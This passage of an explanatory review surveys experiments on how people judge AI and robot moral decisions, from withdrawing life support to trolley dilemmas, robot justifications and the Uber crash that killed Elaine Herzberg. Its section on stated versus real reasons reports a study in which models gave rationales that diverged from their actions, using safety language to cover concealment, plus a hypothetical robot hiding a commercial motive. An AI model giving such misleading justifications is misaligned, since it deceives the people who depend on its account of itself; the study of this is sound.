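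In the invented example, the machines cut wrongful deaths from ten to four, or by 60%. Someone who accepted the AI at 50% would presumably choose the machines there. A person who refused at every step may well object in principle, unless they didn't believe that a machine could be that good.

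## How people judge an AI doctor that withdraws life support

Bigman and Gray mostly asked people whether a machine was fit to decide. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) instead described a decision that a doctor had already made and asked people whether it was right. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* reports their eight experiments with 5,837 people. Most of the experiments were about a patient in a coma whose doctor either switches off his life support or keeps it on.

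Software that predicts which patients will die already exists. Tiwari and colleagues, who develop such software, suggested in 2020 that it could help hospitals use their resources better and give doctors and families an extra opinion in cases of euthanasia.

### Andy's ventilator

The story takes place in 2051, when machine learning has made medical predictions accurate. Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. Either a senior physician or an advanced AI reviews his data and concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness. In one ending the doctor switches off the ventilator that keeps him alive, and in the other the doctor leaves it on. (The researchers call switching it off passive euthanasia. In active euthanasia, a doctor causes death directly, for example with a lethal drug.)

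Participants rated six statements, such as "It is morally wrong to carry out such a decision", on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers reversed the scores for the negative statements and combined all six into a score for moral approval.

In the first experiment, 628 English speakers each read one version. When the doctor switched off the ventilator, approval was 0.76 points higher for the human than for the robot. When the doctor left it on, there was no clear difference. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 301 Czech speakers, where the gap was 0.52 points.

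On the whole, people preferred letting Andy die to keeping him alive, which surprised the researchers. The published differences imply that in the first experiment, a human doctor got about 0.9 points more approval for switching off life support than for continuing it, while a robot got only about 0.1 points more.

### When the AI only recommends

In the next three experiments, one doctor made a recommendation and a second reviewed it and decided. Either could be a machine. The table shows how much higher approval was when both doctors were human.

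| Experiment | Comparison | Gap for switching off | Gap for keeping on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, English speakers | Human doctor and robot doctor | 0.76 | No clear difference |
| 1b, Czech speakers | Human doctor and robot doctor | 0.52 | No clear difference |
| 2a, Finnish speakers | All-human team and all-machine team | 0.81 | Not tested |
| 2b, English speakers | All-human team and all-machine team | 1.04 | Not tested |
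| 3, English speakers | All-human team and all-machine team | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Approval for teams in which an AI recommended and a human decided fell in between. The published figures imply that it was about 0.3 points lower than for the all-human team in the Finnish sample and 0.5 points lower in the English-speaking one. The Finnish difference could be due to chance, but Experiment 3, with 1,154 people, also found that an AI recommendation lowered approval for switching off life support.

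This seems to conflict with Bigman and Gray's finding that most people wanted Dr Jones to decide with HealthComp's advice. But Dr Jones was in charge from the start and could consult the machine, whereas Andy's human doctor reviewed a conclusion a machine had already reached. People may suspect that this kind of review is a formality. If so, a hospital would not get full approval just by having a doctor sign off on the software's recommendation.

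In Laakasuo and colleagues' pooled data, people rated human decisions to end life support about a third of a standard deviation higher than decisions that involved a machine. The gaps were about twice as large in Bigman and Gray's stories about Jason's operation. The studies differed in many ways, but people may object more to giving a machine the job of deciding than to what it does.

### When the patient asks to die

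Andy could not say what he wanted. In Experiment 4 the patient is elderly, terminally ill and conscious. He feels as if he is suffocating, and he repeatedly asks his doctor to end his suffering. The doctor is either a man called Roger or a robot called Roger-X. Each of the 830 participants read one of four endings, in which the doctor

- never starts the respirator,
- starts it and later removes it,
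- gives a risky treatment for the pain, which also kills the patient, or
- sedates the patient deeply in order to end his life.

Overall, people approved of Roger's decisions 0.43 points more than Roger-X's. The gap was small enough to be due to chance only when the doctor removed the respirator, where it was 0.29 points. Laakasuo and colleagues write in their abstract that the gap disappears in active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection. Their results do not support this for the lethal sedation, which significantly lowered approval of the robot compared with the other endings but did not clearly lower approval of the human.

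Even the respirator result is uncertain, because only about 100 people read each version and the data are compatible with a gap of up to 0.70 points, almost as large as the one in Andy's case. The researchers' first analysis also did not find that the gap differed significantly across the four endings.

They suggest that people are especially unwilling to let machines override a patient's autonomy. Some of their earlier work supports this. In a story about a patient who refuses medication, people accepted a human nurse's decision whether or not the nurse forced the patient to take it, but they accepted a robot nurse's decision only if it respected the refusal. But the patient's request cannot fully explain the results of Experiment 4, because he asked to die in all four versions.

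### Doubts about competence

People might approve less of the robot because they trust its prognosis less. This would matter more for switching off, since a patient who is still alive can recover from a wrong prognosis. Let *p* be the chance that Andy would wake up if the ventilator stayed on, *L* the loss if he dies when he would have woken, and *C* the cost of keeping him alive if he never wakes. Switching off is better only if

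*pL* < (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose someone considers the first mistake 99 times as bad as the second. They should then approve of switching off only if *p* is below 1%. If a human's prognosis convinces them that *p* is 0.5%, but a robot's only that it is 2%, they will approve of the human's decision and want the robot to wait. (These numbers are invented, but Laakasuo and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind.)

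Experiment 5 tested whether the doctor's competence affected the judgments of 1,089 people. The text described the doctor as precise and praised by colleagues, or as constantly making mistakes. When both the human and the robot were highly competent, the gap between them for switching off life support shrank to 0.15 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Doubts about competence may therefore explain much of the gap in Andy's case.

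They do not fully explain the gap. It remained when both doctors were incompetent, even though the text described them as having the same faults. When both were highly competent, a new gap appeared in judgments about keeping the patient alive, with people approving of the human's decision 0.47 points more than the robot's. Perhaps people expected an excellent machine to recognise that waiting was pointless, and were more patient with a human who could not bring themselves to withdraw life support. Competence accounted for about 2% of the variation in approval, roughly as much as whether the doctor was human.

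In Experiment 6, which was about explanations, all 1,097 participants read about a competent AI that withdrew life support. In some versions, the AI used a method it could explain, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. In others, it used a method it said was hard to explain, such as a deep neural network. The AI also reported the accuracy of its past predictions, which ranged from 77% to 97%.

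Using an explainable method raised approval by 0.21 points and accounted for less than 1% of the variation in approval. The researchers estimated that a gain of about 12 percentage points in accuracy would raise approval by the same amount. The experiment had no human doctor for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the gap between humans and machines comes from poor explanations. The explanations also covered how the software reached its prediction, so a relative might accept them and still ask why it was right to let the patient die.

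Laakasuo and colleagues registered their studies in advance, but none of their hypotheses held consistently, so they call the whole series exploratory. The difference in Andy's case is well supported, because it appeared in several samples and three languages, but the proposed explanations for it are more tentative.

### Robots at the railway switch

Similar experiments began with a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), 316 people judged a human or a robot facing this choice. They expected the robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected the human to, and blamed the robot more if it did not.

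*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), a follow-up by Malle and Scheutz, used the same dilemma with pictures. Four miners are on a runaway train that will crash into a wall. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI can divert the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner who is wearing a headset and cannot hear it. Participants marked on a slider how much blame the decider deserved. In the third experiment, the decider could instead stop the train by dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks.

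| Experiment and decider | Blame for sacrificing one | Blame for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First, human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, mechanical-looking robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, mechanical-looking robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the human more for acting and the robot slightly more for doing nothing. But this pattern disappeared in the first experiment when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner", and it did not appear in the second, which had 941 participants. In the third, the difference between the human and the illustrated robot was not statistically significant. A robot drawn to look human and an AI without a body both received much the same pattern of blame as a human. In each experiment, between 23% and 36% of participants rejected the idea of blaming a machine.

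Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021) that Japanese and American participants both judged robots more harshly than humans for failing to act. But the review *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that whether a human or an AI made the decision did not affect how *wrong* people considered it. Malle and Scheutz found no clear difference in wrongness either. People may therefore hold humans and robots to the same standard but be more ready to forgive a human who fails to act.

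### Two drunk motorboaters and a fisherman

In trolley problems, the choice that saves more people is also the one that requires action. So if people blame a robot for doing nothing, they may want it to save the greater number, or they may see no point in a robot that does nothing. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) separated these possibilities in *Innocence over utilitarianism* with a rescue story, which they used in eight experiments with 3,752 people.

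In one scenario, two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, putting all three in the sea. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the two motorboaters or the fisherman, so both choices require action. Participants judged the robot more negatively for saving the two motorboaters, who had caused the accident, than for saving the innocent fisherman, so they did not simply expect it to save as many people as possible. They did not make this distinction for the human lifeguard. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern.

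When all the victims were equally innocent or equally at fault, the preference reversed, and people judged the robot more favourably for saving two. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots to whichever norm stands out in a situation more strictly than they hold humans, so a human lifeguard has more freedom to choose.

People object to only some of the decisions machines make. They accepted the robot nurse respecting a refusal and the robot doctor leaving the ventilator on. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), Laakasuo points out that a general dislike of machines making decisions should lower approval of every decision they make, so that dislike alone doesn't explain the objections.

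But the life-support results do not fit the pattern neatly, because Andy's robot doctor lost approval for the choice people generally considered better, while the robot lifeguard lost it for the choice they considered worse. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) offers another explanation. The more than 80 experiments it describes suggest that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. A human doctor who switches off a ventilator might get credit for meaning to be merciful, while a robot would be judged by the death. That explanation fits Andy's case but not the rescue story, where the robot lost approval for the outcome in which more people survived.

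The life-support experiments and a new set of trolley studies by Malle's group total more than 20 studies. Bonnefon, in his *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* (2025), cites them as a sign of how much work a satisfying theory will take. Some researchers find no difference between judgments of humans and machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, used driving, medical and military cases and found that blame depended on whether the decider had broken a norm, not on whether it was human.

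### Should machines follow different norms?

If people do judge machines differently, they may be right to. A person's duties often depend on their abilities and role. A lifeguard must swim out to a drowning man, but a passer-by who cannot swim need not. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) describe how this reasoning could apply to machines. A machine that is better than people at working out consequences might have a stronger duty to choose the best outcome. Some moral rules may also assume qualities that machines lack, such as dignity or intentions of their own.

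In Andy's case, the same reasoning could justify a stricter rule for machines. A doctor who switches off a ventilator decides about one patient, but a hospital chain might use the same program for thousands. If the program underestimates how often people recover from a certain kind of brain injury, it will make the same mistake with every patient who has that injury. Doctors also make mistakes, but different doctors make different ones, and a colleague may notice. It could therefore be reasonable to let a doctor withdraw life support but forbid a program to do so, even if both were right equally often.

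This is a good reason to be cautious about widespread use, but it does not show that the machine's decision about Andy was wrong. His prospects and interests are the same whoever decides, so if letting him die would wrong him, it would wrong him just as much if a human made the decision.

Some of the apparent differences between the norms for humans and robots may be differences in excuses. A lifeguard with seconds to choose between drowning people may panic, so we are reluctant to criticise either choice. A robot does not panic, so it lacks that excuse, but this does not mean a different choice was right for it. Excuses would also explain why the trolley studies found differences in blame but not in judgments of wrongness.

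Another reason for doubt is that the results are fragile. People seemed to blame a robot differently when it was drawn with a human shape, but the drawing can hardly change the robot's duties.

Chen and Xie raise the deeper problem that people design what machines do. They gave 1,002 American adults the story of the mine train. Of those who read about a repairman, 71.1% thought it permissible for him to divert the train, and the figure for the robot was the same. When the text added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the robot's figure fell to 61.8%. Only 62.9% thought it permissible for the engineers to program the robot to divert the train. While 78.7% thought the robot should divert the train, only 65.3% thought the engineers should program it to.

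Participants may have objected to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Either way, anyone who says machines should follow norms of their own must explain why engineers may build a machine to do what they could not defend as their own policy. A hospital that buys software for ending life support is in a similar position to the engineers, because it decides in advance how the software will treat patients it has not yet met.

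### If the machine is no longer incompetent

Part of the gap in Andy's case seems to come from the belief that machines are worse doctors, and that belief is becoming harder to defend. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a *Science* study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients and deciding how to manage their care, including in real emergency cases.

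If people disapprove of a machine's decision only because they wrongly think the machine is incompetent, their disapproval is a reason to inform them better rather than to keep the machine out of the hospital. Experiment 5 suggests that information could help, since the gap in approval between human and AI doctors who switched off life support nearly closed when people read that both doctors were excellent.

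However, deciding whether to let Andy die takes more than a diagnosis of what is wrong with him. His doctors also need a prognosis, an estimate of whether he will ever wake up, and this is harder to check. If they switch off the ventilator, he dies whether the prognosis was right or wrong. A program's record could therefore look perfect even if some of the patients who died might have woken up. To find out how often the program was wrong, researchers would need patients whose doctors had kept them alive against its advice.

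Even a perfect prognosis would not tell us whether Andy would have wanted to go on living in a coma. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Teisseyre and colleagues indicating that people want the family to decide when a patient is comatose. Laakasuo's team suggests that future versions of the story should include the patient's written wishes and the family's consent. Andy's story had neither, so both the human and the robot decided without input from the people who knew him.

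## How explaining and justifying an act changes the blame a machine receives

Suppose a care robot in a nursing home finds a resident, Mrs Lind, on the floor of her room. She asks it not to tell her daughter about the fall, but it tells the daughter anyway. When Mrs Lind complains, the robot could give no account of what it did. It could explain its act: "I told your daughter because my program reports falls to relatives." Or it could justify it: "I told her because you may have hurt your head, and your safety matters more than keeping this private." The explanation gives only the reason the robot acted as it did, while the justification gives the reason the act was right, including the value it served, which is safety.

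Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, compared justifications with mere explanations in three experiments with 3,596 people. Their robots had to break one norm to keep another, so some observers were bound to disapprove. Justifications reduced this disapproval more than explanations did, and did more to restore people's belief that the robot was trustworthy. They worked even on people who disagreed with the robot's choice. The result held when the researchers repeated and extended the experiment.

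Phillips and Malle conclude that people blamed the robot for breaking a norm while crediting it with being able to make trustworthy decisions in general. The justifications therefore did not have to change anyone's mind about the choice itself. If Mrs Lind's neighbour thought that a clear-minded adult may keep a fall to herself, she would still blame the robot, but its justification would show her that it had weighed something serious against Mrs Lind's privacy. From the explanation alone, she could not tell whether the robot had considered Mrs Lind's privacy at all.

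### Mistakes and deliberate choices

Much of the research on restoring trust in robots is about ordinary failures. According to the overview in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), the most effective responses to these failures are explanations, apologies and promises to improve. Detailed explanations work better than a general admission that something went wrong, and adding an apology helps. Promises are risky, because a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

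Trust in a robot is harder to repair after a harmful choice than after an error. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared harm from a wrong assessment, such as failing to detect a threat, with harm from a choice, such as taking the faster route instead of the safer one. Explaining an error repaired every aspect of trust that was measured, but explaining a choice repaired only people's belief in the robot's ability. This makes sense if the explanation confirms people's fear that the robot knew about the danger and put speed first. They would also need to know why speed mattered so much, which a justification could explain.

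Other results suggest that what a robot says about its behaviour has a limited effect on how people judge it. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021), a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour by appealing to its own interests, to other people's interests, or to what was good, logical or normal. People who watched it on video judged it much the same whichever explanation it gave. When the robot was in the room, the explanation made one notable difference. People held the robot less responsible for restricting someone's freedom if it appealed to what was normal. An appeal to what is good is closer to a justification than an appeal to logic is, so these results are evidence against justifications having a large effect in every situation. Justifications may reduce blame most when observers can see that two norms conflict.

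Making amends may also work better than explaining or apologizing. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after moral and performance failures, and compensation worked best. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review in which no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored trust in a robot's integrity.

### What people ask before they blame

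The path model of blame (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) helps explain why a justification can lower blame in a way that an explanation cannot. In this model, someone who sees that an event has broken a norm asks whether an agent caused it, and then whether the agent did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer asks about the agent's reasons, and good reasons lower the blame. If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether it could have.

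The table applies these questions to two versions of the care robot case. In the first, the robot decides to tell the daughter. In the second, a software fault sends her a message that the robot was supposed to withhold.

| Question | The robot decides to tell her | A fault sends the message |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot cause the disclosure? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it do so intentionally? | Yes | No |
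| What were its reasons? | Mrs Lind might have a head injury | The question does not arise |
| Should it have prevented the disclosure? | The question does not arise | Yes, it was supposed to keep her secret |
| Could it have prevented it? | The question does not arise | Only if it could check messages before they went out |

In the first version, the open question is what reasons the robot had, and the justification answers it. A neighbour who puts privacy first will still blame the robot, but less than she might have, because a possible head injury is a much better reason than a taste for gossip. The bare explanation, that the program reports falls to relatives, barely answers the question. It may even make her doubt that the robot decided anything and shift her attention to whoever wrote the program.

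In the second version, observers need an explanation. If the robot can show that the message went out before it could check, then it has shown that it could not have prevented the disclosure. This fits Kox and colleagues' finding that explanations repair trust more fully after errors than after choices.

In an interview in *Blame Series Bonus*, Aghapour asked Malle whether the psychological mechanisms of blame are tuned to human individuals. Malle said they are, because people can learn them only with other humans. When a machine acts, some observers may refuse to consider anything beyond whether it acted intentionally, or may not accept that it has reasons at all.

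A person can find a machine's reason convincing and still give the machine no credit for it. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, participants received moral advice from either a robot or a human. They felt the same conflict between saving more lives and obeying moral principles in both cases, but several dismissed the robot as a source of moral advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants who followed the robot's advice gave reasons of their own, for example that fewer deaths were better.

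### Why good reasons do not make a machine responsible

Angela Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Even if she is right, a good answer doesn't by itself make the care robot responsible, because giving an answer is different from being answerable. A press secretary can give excellent reasons for a minister's decision without being answerable for it, and a murderer who refuses to speak is still answerable for the murder.

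Smith holds that an agent is answerable for an act only if the act reflects the agent's own judgement. The robot would resemble the press secretary if one program reported every fall and another made up respectable reasons for the reports. It would be more like the minister if it told the daughter because of the possible head injury and would otherwise have kept the secret.

Mrs Lind could find out more by arguing with the robot. Suppose she replies that a nurse had already examined her head and found nothing wrong. If the robot knew this, its justification fails, and an answerable agent would have to admit that or point to some other danger. If it did not know, it could say so and explain why it had not asked. A robot that only repeated its first sentence would not be taking part in Wallace's exchange of "criticism and justification", which requires an agent that can concede when its justification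 fails.

Mrs Lind is owed an answer whether or not the robot can do this. Another view is that a human being should give it to her.

### The people who owe the answer

In a 2020 article, Mark Coeckelbergh described responsibility as a relation between the agent who acts and the "patient", his term for the person who is affected by the act and may demand reasons for it. He assumes that only humans can be responsible agents.

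On this view, AI should be explainable because the people who use it owe reasons to the people it affects. If the nursing home's staff cannot find out why the robot told Mrs Lind's daughter, they cannot give Mrs Lind the reasons they owe her. It also matters whether Mrs Lind can understand the explanation. She might learn nothing from a technical report that satisfies the robot's engineers.

Baum and colleagues describe in more detail what the human in charge has to answer for. In one of their cases, the research leader's AI agent declines so many meetings that a student loses contact with his supervisor. The student can demand an answer from her. She might offer a justification, denying any fault by showing that the agent was right to put urgent commitments first. Or she might offer an excuse, admitting that her instructions should have treated students' requests differently but denying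 that she deserves blame, because she could not reasonably have known this. She could also reply that the agent did not cause the harm, or that it was not her job to guard against it. If none of these replies is true, she can only acknowledge what happened or apologise.

The student is entitled to a reply even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent took into account. He is also entitled to one even if the leader did everything right, which is why Baum and colleagues call her answerability "strict". Shoemaker's view of answerability raises an objection, because he thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. The leader had an earlier opportunity to respond to the reasons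 against harms of that type, because she could take precautions against them.

Kiener's reply makes it reasonable to question the leader, but she may not be able to tell the student why the agent turned *him* down, which is what he most wants to know. She can explain why she used an agent and what she told it about students, but perhaps not why it ranked his message below a conference invitation. The commander in the earlier example has the same difficulty with the family of the radio operator her weapon killed.

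Baum and colleagues would require records that people can compare with the instructions the agent received. They think people should put off using a high-risk system if it cannot provide usable records. They also warn that written instructions and regular inspections can create the appearance of control without actual control. The student also needs some power of his own, because a right to question the leader does little to help him if the university does not recognise it or he has no means of pursuing it.

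### Justifying a decision that nobody can explain

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that an algorithm's decision can be justified even if nobody can explain it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood so that the transfusion service will test him for it. His wish for a test explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting patients at risk.

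In another example, Tom needs a kidney, and an algorithm has placed him low in the queue. He asks why. The model may be too complex for anyone to follow, but some programs produce explanations after the fact. One, LIME, builds a simple linear model that approximates the complex one around a single case, then reports which factors mattered in the simple model. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalisation. A straight line can follow a curve near one point but not everywhere, so the explanation that fits Tom may not fit the next patient.

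To see the problem, suppose that a patient's score is *x*², where *x* is some medical measurement. Near a given value *a*, the straight line that fits best is

*x*² ≈ *a*² + 2*a*(*x* − *a*).

A patient with a measurement of 1 would learn that each extra unit adds about 2 points, while a patient with a measurement of 3 would learn that it adds about 6. The same rule produced both scores, but neither patient would learn what it is.

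Knowing the rule an algorithm follows would not be enough to make people trust it either. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple, completely transparent and fair, except that it cuts the chances of getting an organ by a tenth for anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

Babic and colleagues think Tom needs to know whether his place on the transplant list is fair. People can judge this by comparing his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years of life he would gain with those of the other patients. They can also insist that race should play no part. In an extreme version of the example, the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health, including Tom at number 57. That outcome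 would be hard to justify however well anyone explained it. It might be justified if the hospital had assigned the places by coin toss, but Babic and colleagues think drawing lots is normally the wrong way to allocate organs.

Some researchers conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if they do not understand it. Doctors have relied on paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works. Similarly, American appeals courts review a trial judge's written reasons and normally do not ask what actually motivated her decision.

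The argument works better for judging decisions than for judging whoever made them. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeals court would take notice if the trial judge had accepted a bribe. Her verdict might be correct and her written reasons sound, but she would still deserve blame because the bribe motivated her. In the path model, too, blame depends on the agent's reasons for acting, and a good reason that played no part in the act is not one of them.

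The algorithm's real reasons also matter for future cases. Suppose it put Tom in 57th place because of his postcode, but a good medical reason happened to support the same place. Officials could justify his position, but the next patient from his district might be ranked by postcode with no medical reason to support it. Officials would have to check many placements to discover the pattern, so Babic and colleagues' view depends heavily on their requirement that the algorithm be reliable.

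Babic and colleagues also think that humans should provide the justifications, at least for now. Like Talat and colleagues in their criticism of Delphi, they point out that the majority can be wrong about morality. On this view, the nursing home's staff should justify the disclosure to Mrs Lind, even if the robot could do so more eloquently.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

When a robot justifies an act, it claims that there was a good reason for the act and that it acted for that reason. Mrs Lind can judge for herself whether the reason was good, but she usually has to trust that the robot acted on it.

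One reason for doubt about language models is that chatbots changed their moral advice when Cheung and colleagues merely reworded the question.

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) examined how training affects both what models do and how they defend it. They made two further versions of each of three small open models, one trained on everyday rules about fairness and cheating and the other on rewritten rules that broke those norms. They also wrote 100 dilemmas. In half of them, an AI assistant discovers that its user is hiding something from a partner, such as an addiction, and must conceal or reveal it. In the other half, an AI administrator learns that favouritism decided an appointment, and must process the decision silently or leak the evidence to the losing candidate.

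Training on the broken rules shifted the models' usual rationale from following safety rules to self-interest. The rationales from these versions presented concealment as a way to protect the user or avoid bad consequences, and used phrases associated with safety, such as "setting boundaries", to justify withholding information. In all three models, the researchers found that the stated rationale systematically diverged from the chosen action. General instructions added before the dilemma could bring out or suppress these patterns.

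The experiment shows that a model can keep using the language of responsible behaviour after training has changed how it acts. It does not show how often commercial systems give misleading reasons, because the models were far smaller than today's leading systems and the researchers had deliberately trained some of them on bad norms.

Nguyen and colleagues still think such rationales are worth recording. They treat accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to others, who can question and judge it but must rely on the account they receive. Even a rationale that a model writes after acting can help an auditor trace bad conduct to the norms in the model's training data. But the same rationale may be a poor guide to how much blame anyone deserves.

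### How a good justification can hide a bad reason

Suppose the company that runs Mrs Lind's robot earns a fee whenever a worried relative orders extra care, and has set the robot to report falls to prompt these orders. The robot tells her daughter about a fall and says it did so because it was concerned about a head injury. Anyone who believes this explanation will blame the robot and the company less than they would if they knew about the fee.

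How much the justification should count depends on how likely the robot was to give it in either case. In terms of odds,

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(justification if safety was the reason) / P(justification if the fee was the reason).

Suppose the family thinks at first that the two reasons are equally likely. If the robot mentions safety 90% of the time when safety was the reason, and only 10% of the time when it was not, hearing the justification should raise their confidence from 50% to 90%. But a fluent language model might mention safety 90% of the time either way. Then the family's confidence should stay at 50%, however moving the speech was. (The numbers are invented.)

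People do not seem to make this adjustment reliably. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reviews earlier experiments in which explanations that gave no real insight into how a system decided still made it seem more trustworthy. In others, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

An explanation can reduce suspicion just by being plausible. When an offer is too generous, such as a cookie with two dollars for taking it, people tend to imagine hidden risks or bad intentions. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, noticed that robots in earlier studies had justified the offer by saying they had eaten cookies with friends, which is hard to believe of a robot. They found that plausible explanations reduced the suspicion. But a plausible explanation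 can be false, and sometimes the suspicion is correct.

The effect that Phillips and Malle found could be harmful as well as useful. If justifications lower blame, a company has a reason to build machines that give them, whether or not they are true. Babic and colleagues see a similar danger in human justifications, which can become an "opiate for the masses" and placate people who ought to object.

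People might react strongly if they discovered the deception. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked people to account for different deceptions by robots. People offered the fewest justifications when a robot hid something about itself, such as the fact that it was recording. They were also most likely in those cases to say that someone else was involved. A robot that gives a better reason in place of its real one also hides something about itself. But Mrs Lind can object only if she finds out about the fee, and the robot's justification makes her less likely to look for it.

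She would be better protected if an inspector checked whether the robot acts on the reasons it gives. The inspector could first present it with falls in which a nurse had already ruled out an injury, and then remove the fee to see whether the reports stopped.

### Who asks for an explanation

European data protection law refers to a right to obtain an explanation of certain automated decisions and to challenge them, but such safeguards protect people only if they use them. Hüholt ran two experiments to test whether people would ask for an explanation of an AI's moral decision.

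In each experiment, participants read about a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident. Some read a version where the choice was about which pedestrians to hit, and others read one where only property was at risk. Participants first said what they would do and then saw what the AI had decided. They could click to read a detailed explanation of its decision, which took no extra time because they had to wait a minute and a half whether they clicked or not.

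In the first experiment, with 393 participants, 85% asked for the explanation when lives were at stake and 88% when only property was, a difference that could be due to chance. The moral dilemma made people expect to feel more anxious reading the explanation, by about half a point on a four-point scale, but this did not make them less likely to ask for it. Curiosity was the best predictor of who asked.

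People who agreed with the AI differed from people who did not, which the averages don't show. The table shows the estimated share of each group who asked for an explanation.

| | Only property at risk | Lives at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decided as the participant would have | 84% | 88% |
| The AI decided differently | 91% | 77% |

When only property was at risk, disagreement seems to have made people more curious. When lives were at stake, people who disagreed with the AI were less likely than those who agreed to ask for its reasons. The 77% figure came from a group of only 50 participants, so this result was uncertain. Hüholt therefore ran a second experiment with 492 participants, balancing the numbers who agreed and disagreed with the AI.

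People who wanted to protect the opinion they already had were less likely to ask for the explanation, especially when the AI had decided against them. Those who were curious or mainly wanted to get the answer right were more likely to ask. Moral dilemmas strengthened people's wish to defend their opinions.

These participants were onlookers to imaginary accidents and had nothing else to do. Someone whose mother had died might want an explanation much more, or be unable to bear reading it. A busy doctor who has to approve an AI's recommendations might stop opening the explanations after the first week.

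Phillips and Malle found that a justification can restore some trust even among people who disagree with a robot's choice. Hüholt's results suggest that, when lives are at stake, many of those people will not look for a justification. A robot that gives its reasons unasked would reach more of them than one that explains itself only when they press a button. But those reasons could be false, and people who never open the detailed explanation are unlikely to notice.

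## Where blame goes when the machine cannot be held liable

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car could not stand trial, and prosecutors charged only its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

### What the car detected and what the company had done

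The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected or did |
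|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | An unknown object or a vehicle, alternately | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Directly in the car's path, but it held off braking for one second |
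| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's lane. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

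Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact. Her phone records show she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone, and that the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had no safety division and had done little about this risk. In the autumn of 2017 it had gone from two operators in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but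 seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at the recordings of Vasquez.

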